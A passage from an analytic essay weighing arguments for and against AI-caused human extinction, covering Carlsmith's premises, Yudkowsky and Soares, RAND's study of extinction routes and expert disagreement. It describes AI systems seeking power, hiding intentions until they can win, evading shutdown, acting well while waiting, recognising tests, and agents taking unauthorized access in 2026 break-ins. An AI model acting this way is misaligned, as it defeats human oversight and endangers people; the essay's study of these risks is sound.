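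This is good evidence against the view that a model's abilities are unrelated, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. The factor describes differences among existing models, which were trained with very different amounts of data and computing power. If more of both improves every score, the scores will rise together even when the skills have little in common. The factor also can't cover an ability that no benchmark measures, such as keeping control of a country whose people are fighting back.

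*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a later essay from Notes from the Circus, supports Pinker's side by arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence lies on a scale with equal steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then drew a straight line to general intelligence by 2027. The line means little unless the gaps between these levels can be compared in size. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's date but a much less serious one to Alexander's argument, which only requires that we can tell which of two systems is more intelligent.

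On the difficulty of saying whether AI or humans are ahead, Alexander cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* mockingly argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions. A snake can be longer than a person and also thinner, but a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

The joke works because the ship is ahead in every way that matters, which is not yet true of AI. Alexander agrees that models are better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects models to overtake people even where models are now weak, if they keep improving. His argument therefore depends mostly on that trend continuing, which the existence of a general factor can't guarantee.

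Pinker's point about experiment is stronger than his point about quantity. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer without a real-world experiment. In the laboratory trial described earlier, access to AI made no clear difference to novices. But to be dangerous, a system only needs to know enough to beat the people trying to stop it, who also have to learn by observation. And some harmful skills, including hacking, need very little laboratory work.

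In the letters, Pinker also says that doomsday stories are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He criticises the story of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, for this confusion and for the assumption that an AI would pursue a single goal fanatically. Those claims could be true even of a system with unlimited ability. According to the same report, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight.

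On 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027 was only six weeks away. That is a little unfair, because 2027 was the year the authors thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive when they published, and people die in the scenario in 2030.

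Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". She also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it. In her reading, their disagreement is about the nature of AI.

### Whether capability becomes power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) try to make much of this dispute unnecessary. They see AI as an important but "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, meaning that people will take decades to work it into the economy and can stay in control of it while they do.

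"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing better methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Similarly, a better AI model may be released in a day but take many years to change how a hospital runs.

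Organisations tend to be slowest to adopt AI where mistakes would do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical software company. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to demand proof that AI is reliable before trusting it with any important decision. In their view, a badly misaligned system would fail in small ways and lose its users' trust long before anyone gave it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

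They also distinguish intelligence from power. People today have roughly the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but vastly more control over their surroundings, because they have inherited tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI system that tried to take over would face people who had all of these and AI tools as well.

This is probably the best of the skeptical arguments because it doesn't require AI to stop improving. It is also consistent with the gap between how AI systems score on benchmarks and how they perform in real work. But it assumes that AI gets power only when someone grants it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them.

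Adoption can also be slow on average but very fast in a few places. AI companies adopt their own models first, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI. If a dangerous system appeared inside such a company, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the system would still have to get from the company's computers to control of the outside world. That is a real obstacle, but its size depends on security at a handful of companies, whose security record in 2026 was poor.

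### How predictions about limits have fared

Skeptics have often supported their theories with examples of things models could not do, and many of those examples can now be checked against newer models. Marcus found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds one more. In the 2022 exchange, Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and, by Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, but models were soon able to do this too.

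LeCun made a bolder prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. GPT-4 handled questions of that kind about a year later. Dean Ball's essay *2023* describes the same change from a user's point of view. GPT-2 failed when he tried it on simple classification tasks for policy research, but by 2023 those tasks were trivial for models. The essay explains why Ball is not a doomer, so he had no need to exaggerate the progress.

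A published example is an imperfect test because it may end up in the next model's training data. Benchmarks with hidden questions are better. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, and Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 consists of research-level problems.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
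| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer a rule from a few coloured grids | Single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think set the ARC-AGI-2 score in the table, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the other two. On ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every game, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a second score for Astra, 99.9%, from the same day. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. The lower score used a standard harness, and the higher one used memory features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is fairer for comparing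 models, but the higher one may matter more for judging danger, because an attacker can use any harness that works.

There are reasons for some caution about the mathematics scores. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the early score comes from 50 Tier 4 problems and the later one from a revised set of 43. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the original problems. But models have since gone beyond tests with known answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. In *AI #196*, he reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians will need time to check these results, but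 even if a good part of them turned out to be wrong, it would be hard to maintain that the models only repeat what they have read.

The skeptics have done much better on timing. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People who doubted these predictions were right. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to the problem of models making things up. He was right too, and GPT-5 didn't arrive until August 2025.

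Geoffrey Hinton's best-known mistaken prediction also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans.

Nobody has kept a complete record of the skeptics' predictions, and Alexander picked ones that count against Pinker. Still, in these examples the skeptics were usually right that a product or a social change would come later than promised, but usually wrong when they predicted that models would not learn a particular task. Professional forecasters, who have no theory of intelligence to defend, have also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

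### What the record supports

Most of the failed predictions were based on the same argument, that a model can't do some simple thing, so it must lack something basic, so the method behind it will never do that thing. The model usually couldn't do the thing, and it may sometimes have lacked something basic, but the conclusion about the method was wrong so often that a new example of this argument should now carry little weight.

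Suppose one person thinks each new generation of models has an 80% chance of being a disappointment, and another thinks the chance is 10%. Four good generations in a row would have a probability of 0.16% on the first view and about 66% on the second. That is a likelihood ratio of about 400 in favour of the second view, enough to outweigh most people's initial confidence that a limit is near. But anyone who holds the second view should still give the fifth generation a 10% chance of disappointing. We would expect to see a run of successes before a limit as well as without one, and companies could run short of money, electricity or good data at a point we can't predict from past scores.

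Alexander's remark that nobody knows where the limit lies also weakens his own case slightly, because he cannot then assume that the limit is far above human ability at everything that matters. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped just short of the human level in every dangerous skill, and in mathematics it evidently has not stopped there.

The scores are much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that models would fail at puzzles or proofs. Refuting them would require evidence of AI systems gaining lasting control over money, machines or people faster than institutions can respond. The break-ins of 2026 provide a little of that evidence, but a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis provides almost none.

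Great ability also would not make a system lethal by itself. Kaplan's comparison with aliens is poor, because companies are spending billions of dollars to build AI and not to bring aliens here. But he can reasonably accept every score in the table and still ask why a system that could kill everyone would do it.

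## Judging the argument for extinction step by step

People who expect extinction would answer Kaplan that the system could cause extinction without aiming to kill anyone. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more if it keeps running, controls more resources and stops anyone from changing that goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. People could then be in the way, because they try to switch the system off or use land and energy that it could use for something else.

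The argument for extinction builds on this idea in five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. The misaligned systems gain power in order to pursue those goals.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Everyone dies.

Anyone who doubts even one step has a reason to think this kind of extinction is unlikely. The argument leaves out disasters in which someone uses an obedient AI system to make a weapon, and those would add to the total risk.

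### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on an argument like this. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. He considers AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy.

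Carlsmith thinks this danger differs from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown because the AI would be seeking power. Radioactive waste is hard to contain, but it doesn't work against the people trying to contain it. For each of his premises, he gives the probability that it comes true by 2070, assuming all the premises before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
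| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | AI may progress more slowly than he expects |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised tools that don't plan may do the work just as well |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove the tendency, or tests may reveal it |
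| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may lead people to fix the problem first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still regain control after damage on that scale |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI might turn out to be good |

Multiplying the six gives

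0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but the note doesn't mention which premises he had changed his mind about.

A reader in late 2026 may think the first two premises are close to certain, since companies are spending enormous sums to build AI agents and the agents are improving quickly. Multiplying the other four probabilities then gives about 10%. Those four might also need to go up, because Carlsmith assumed researchers would have decades to work on alignment, and they will have less time if the systems arrive early.

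His reason for doubting the fourth premise is also easier to examine now. He expected a good number of "warning shots", meaning failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. The break-ins of 2026 fit that description, so the premise now depends partly on how companies and governments respond. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as more specific claims, one of which is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The experiments in which models recognised tests are directly relevant to that claim.

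Carlsmith's argument ends with people permanently losing power, which might not kill them. To get a probability of extinction, we have to replace his sixth premise, which is about how bad that loss would be, with the chance that everyone dies once humanity has lost power. His probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 5.4%. If half of such cases ended in extinction, the probability of extinction would be 2.7%, and if one in ten did, it would be about 0.5%.

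Carlsmith doesn't estimate that chance, but he gives reasons on both sides. A system might kill people because they were competing with it or trying to shut it down. But it might instead gain power peacefully, by selling services that people want, and developers might remove any willingness to hurt people even if the system still sought power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes Carlsmith's scenarios as ultimately leading to extinction, but none of his premises requires anyone to die after humanity loses power.

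### What multiplication does to an estimate

Someone who gives each of six premises a probability of 90% gets a product of 53%, while someone who gives each 50% gets 1.6%. Their results differ this much even though both might say they are unsure about every premise. Carlsmith found the same problem in his own numbers. He got about 1% with low but believable values and about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The product is therefore a poor measure of the risk, though the separate probabilities show which premises he doubts.

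One objection to judging a claim by its steps is that people find long, vivid stories too convincing. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave them a reason to imagine the break. A detailed account of how AI takes over may have the same effect on its readers. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks visions of the future like this are generally wrong.

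Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, makes the opposite complaint. He argues that anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

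One surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong. But the six stages were not independent, because a candidate who has survived three of them is probably stronger than people thought. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and a 90% chance at each later stage he reached, his overall chance would have been about 30%.

Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises to avoid this mistake, but he admits that it is hard to imagine what we would think if we learned that those premises were true. Somebody who learned that alignment was very hard would have more reason to expect later corrections to fail too. People are also reluctant to give any premise a probability of 99%, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a developer might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without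 a strong incentive. Carlsmith thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for such cases.

One way to check the estimate is to divide the argument into a different number of steps and see whether the answer changes. When Carlsmith reduced his argument from six premises to three, he gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is mildly reassuring, but he concedes that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the two results were hardly independent.

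### Yudkowsky and Soares, and Marcus's reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think 5% or 10% is far too low. The main claim of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*). Because the claim is conditional, a person could accept it and still think extinction unlikely if she expects governments to ban superintelligence or developers to find a much better method.

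Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how AI is trained. Developers don't write goals into a model but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like sweet food and sex and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something strange, that it would have a use for all the matter and energy it could get, and that people would lose any conflict with it.

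Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution worrying too, but he points out that no one was steering evolution. Developers choose how to train a model, can test it as they go and can start again.

For someone who takes Carlsmith's first two premises for granted, his other four leave a 10% chance of catastrophe. To reach the other estimate, 95%, in four steps, each step would need a probability of almost 99%. Yudkowsky would object to dividing the argument this way, because he thinks nearly every path from an unaligned superintelligence ends in extinction. His whole case then depends on whether he is right about such systems in general. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares write, finds three explicit and two implicit premises in their book and concludes that it proves a good deal less than it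 claims.

Marcus calls the book the best attempt he has seen to explain how AI could cause extinction, but still finds it unconvincing. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist eventually, though he thinks it is further away than the companies expect. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and he thinks readers have to suspend disbelief about why nobody unplugs them. His main complaint is about the final step, because he has never seen a good explanation of how a superintelligent machine wanting to take over would lead to the death of every person. In his view, the argument's proponents underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

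Marcus has these objections, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he summed up his advice about the book as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

Soares addressed most of these points, although not as a reply to Marcus, in a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026. On motive, he said that the AI doesn't need to be hostile. If running more computers helps it pursue its goal, and it doesn't care about people, it will turn the world into a place where people can't live. On unplugging, he thinks people will lose the chance without noticing. Once robots can build power plants, factories and more robots, the machines can keep running without people, and it will be too late to ask to turn them off. On the final step, he said that he worries about an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and make its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes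 ours.

Yudkowsky often explains this last answer with chess. A beginner playing the best chess program can predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict the program's moves. So we can be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will happen.

The comparison is partly fair, but in chess both sides start with the same pieces. A program that began with only its king and pawns would lose to a decent club player, however well it calculated. A new AI system would start with no army, factories or land, while its opponents would have all three. Marcus's remark about war is strongest here, because supplies and territory have often mattered more than clever planning. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the system would stay quiet until it had enough resources to win. That is possible, but it adds a step that could fail, because the system would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

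The claim about goals is probably the weakest part of the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that developers can't choose a model's goals precisely, and Hubinger, who works on the problem, agrees that nobody has solved it for superintelligence. But a system with imperfect goals can still care about people. If it controlled vast resources and cared even slightly, it might leave people enough to live on.

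### Whether AI could kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the final step in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they defined extinction as the death of every human being.

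*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. Some people would survive, though billions might die.

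Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.9999% to leave only about 8,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the attacker would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

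The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to arrange their production without international monitors noticing.

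According to Vermeer, a system would need four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. He opposes stopping AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases, watch for pandemics and fund safety research.

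The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites this work as a reason not to worry, and claims that the team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. But Vermeer himself says his team expected to find no credible route to extinction and couldn't rule out two of the three it studied. That result is stronger evidence than the same finding would be from a team that had expected to find a threat.

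A system might not need to adopt extinction as an objective, because Soares expects people to die as a side effect. A system that covered the planet with factories might make it too hot for people without aiming to kill them. The need to operate without people is a much stronger constraint, especially on predictions of early extinction. People still run the power stations and chip factories, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own schedule for selling humanoid robots, according to the CNN report. A system that wanted to survive would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them. Extinction by 2030 is therefore much less likely than a loss of control by 2030.

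### Whether anyone can test the claim

RAND's researchers could study only the routes they could think of. Soares replies that a superintelligence would find others, and he has a point. Nobody in 1900 could have described a nuclear weapon. Ruling out dangers one by one also understates the total risk if the list is incomplete. If there were five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 41%.

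His critics reply that this answer could defend almost any prediction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in biology, called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies keep most people from making them. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though the three were also defending their own company against critics who say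 its work will destroy the world.

The objection is right that we can't test the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill us. No experiment on a weaker system could refute it, and if it came true, nobody would be left to record the result. But the claim that no AI system could ever do so is just as hard to test. An untestable claim may still be true, so we have to judge how likely it is.

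Other parts of the argument can be tested. Researchers can find out whether models resist being shut down, whether they seek access they don't need, and whether training gives them the goals that developers intended. But Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years while it waited for a better opportunity. If such a system would behave as well as an aligned one, good behaviour is very weak evidence that a model is aligned.

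If an event would raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction, the estimate must fall if the event doesn't happen. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks there is an even chance of serious break-ins by AI agents this year, and would raise her estimate to 15% if they happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 5% if they don't. Anyone who treated the break-ins of 2026 as confirmation should be able to say how much a year without serious break-ins would have lowered their estimate.

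The history of nuclear weapons also suggests a limit on unknown routes to extinction. Physicists discovered the necessary facts through years of experiments, and the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. A superintelligence might need far less time and fewer workers, but it would probably still need materials, equipment and tests, all of which people could notice. It seems reasonable to assign some probability to routes nobody has thought of, but hard to justify near-certainty that one would work.

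### Popular counterarguments

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that critics often make in the press. Uuk, a coauthor, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper isn't written from a neutral position. But it sets out each argument in enough detail for readers to judge.

The *Distraction Argument* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems and misinformation. Critics add that it attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. These examples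 predate the wave of alarm in September 2026, which may have had different effects. The argument is about what warnings do to society, so even if it is right, it doesn't change how likely AI is to cause extinction.

According to the *Argument from Human Frailty*, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should work on those failings and needn't spend much on studying AI takeovers. The Los Angeles Times column argues similarly, blaming the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI for switching off safeguards. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as human frailty, the claim that frailty causes the danger is trivially true, and we may still need to study takeovers to learn which decisions matter. The argument is mostly about where to spend money, and it gives little reason to lower the probability of extinction, because people will probably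 go on being careless.

The *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument* does bear on the truth of the claim, because it concerns whether people would fail to stop a dangerous system. Pinker has written that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Others point out that people would also have to hand over resources, automate the whole economy and give the system access to weapons, and could refuse at each step. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

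Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are weak, since a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers. This follows partly from their definition of superintelligence as far exceeding people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. A dangerous system might be much less capable than that, and then the later checkpoints could stop it.

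They think deciding not to build such a system is more promising, but they warn that people may not recognise the danger in time or manage to agree. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Carlsmith gives some reasons to be more hopeful. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power, and people have so far chosen not to clone humans.

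The checkpoints are less reassuring if they would fail for the same reason. Five independent checkpoints, each with an even chance of stopping a dangerous system, would stop it 97% of the time. If they always failed together, for example because of competition between companies, the figure would be only 50%. Optimists who count checkpoints without allowing for this can make the same mistake Silver made when he counted stages.

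### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any estimate of a risk also depends on the argument behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

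The vertical bar means "given". A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound.

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The sound case adds 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the flawed case adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

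A 1% chance that an argument is flawed is not high. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. An argument can fail because the general theory is wrong, the model doesn't fit the case, or someone miscalculates.

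The possibility of a flawed argument matters for anyone who puts the risk from AI at practically zero. Suppose a skeptic's argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 2% in that case, her overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than one in a million.

Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 99% likely if the argument for doom is sound and 10% likely if it is flawed. If he allows a 20% chance of a flaw, his overall estimate falls to about 81%. With a 40% chance, it falls to about 63%. A chance of that size seems reasonable because the argument is about machines that don't exist, relies on comparisons with evolution and chess, and has no calculation that anyone can check.

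The formula has much less effect on moderate estimates. Someone who gets 5% from Carlsmith's premises and would say 5% without them stays at 5%, however likely the argument is to be flawed. An independent second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the remaining doubt, but no argument can remove it.

The hardest number to find is usually P(X|not A), the probability a person would give X if she knew the argument had failed. She can't get it from the argument itself, and many people would look first to what AI experts believe.

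## What the opinions of AI experts are worth

AI experts give very different estimates of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. A layperson who wants to rely on experts has to choose between them without knowing enough to check their work.

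In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can sensibly choose which expert to believe when experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and the opinions of people who can judge expertise, signs of bias, and track records.

### Goldman's evidence applied to AI

A layperson often can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this advantage for their side in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that some eminent scientists dismiss the danger without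 offering much of a counterargument. That is true of some, but Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor have all argued their case at length, so neither side clearly wins on this test.

Credentials don't help much either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, but LeCun thinks the warnings are silly.

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs as evidence of bias. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Both AI developers and some of their critics also have money at stake. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect, because the people a layperson would ask for a second opinion share it.

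He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't work out when the next solar eclipse will be, but they can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Predictions about extinction can't be checked this way, because someone who says that AI won't kill everyone would seem right until the day it did.

We can only check experts' forecasts on related questions, such as how fast AI will improve. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than the typical expert does, but it doesn't show that experts underestimate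 the danger.

### What AI researchers are expert in

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and has the skill to answer new questions about it. People who build AI models know a great deal about how training works, what models can do and how they go wrong, so they are good judges of whether anyone knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals. But the argument that AI could cause extinction also depends on claims about biology, war and the behaviour of governments, and people don't learn about those subjects by training models.

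Marcus makes a version of this objection when he complains that the people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work. Scripps News reports that Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both computer science and microbiology, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. He says the pieces have to go together in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. If making a virus were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

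AI experts lack expertise in some parts of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but no established field covers the whole question. A virologist knows how hard it is for people to make a virus, but has no special knowledge of what a superintelligence could do. If we ignored everyone who lacked expertise in some part of the argument, we would also have to ignore skeptics such as Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker, who study the mind and are not authorities on war.

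So the objection is a good reason to give an AI researcher's p(doom) less weight than her opinion about alignment, but no reason to think the true risk is lower. It is also a reason to ask different people about different steps, as RAND did when it studied only whether AI could kill everyone. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They largely agreed on the core findings, including that AI is improving faster than many experts had expected and that current ways of managing the risks are insufficient. But they disagreed about how severe the risks may become, which is the most important question for judging warnings of extinction.

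Yudkowsky and Soares see this kind of disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. They think practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. If physicists had still been arguing about the basics while setting off larger and larger explosions, their disagreement would not have been reassuring.

Some people who warn of extinction argue that disagreement among the builders of a powerful technology shouldn't reassure anyone, and they are right. But if the field resembles alchemy, as they also say, it is hard to see how they can be nearly certain what a superintelligence would do.

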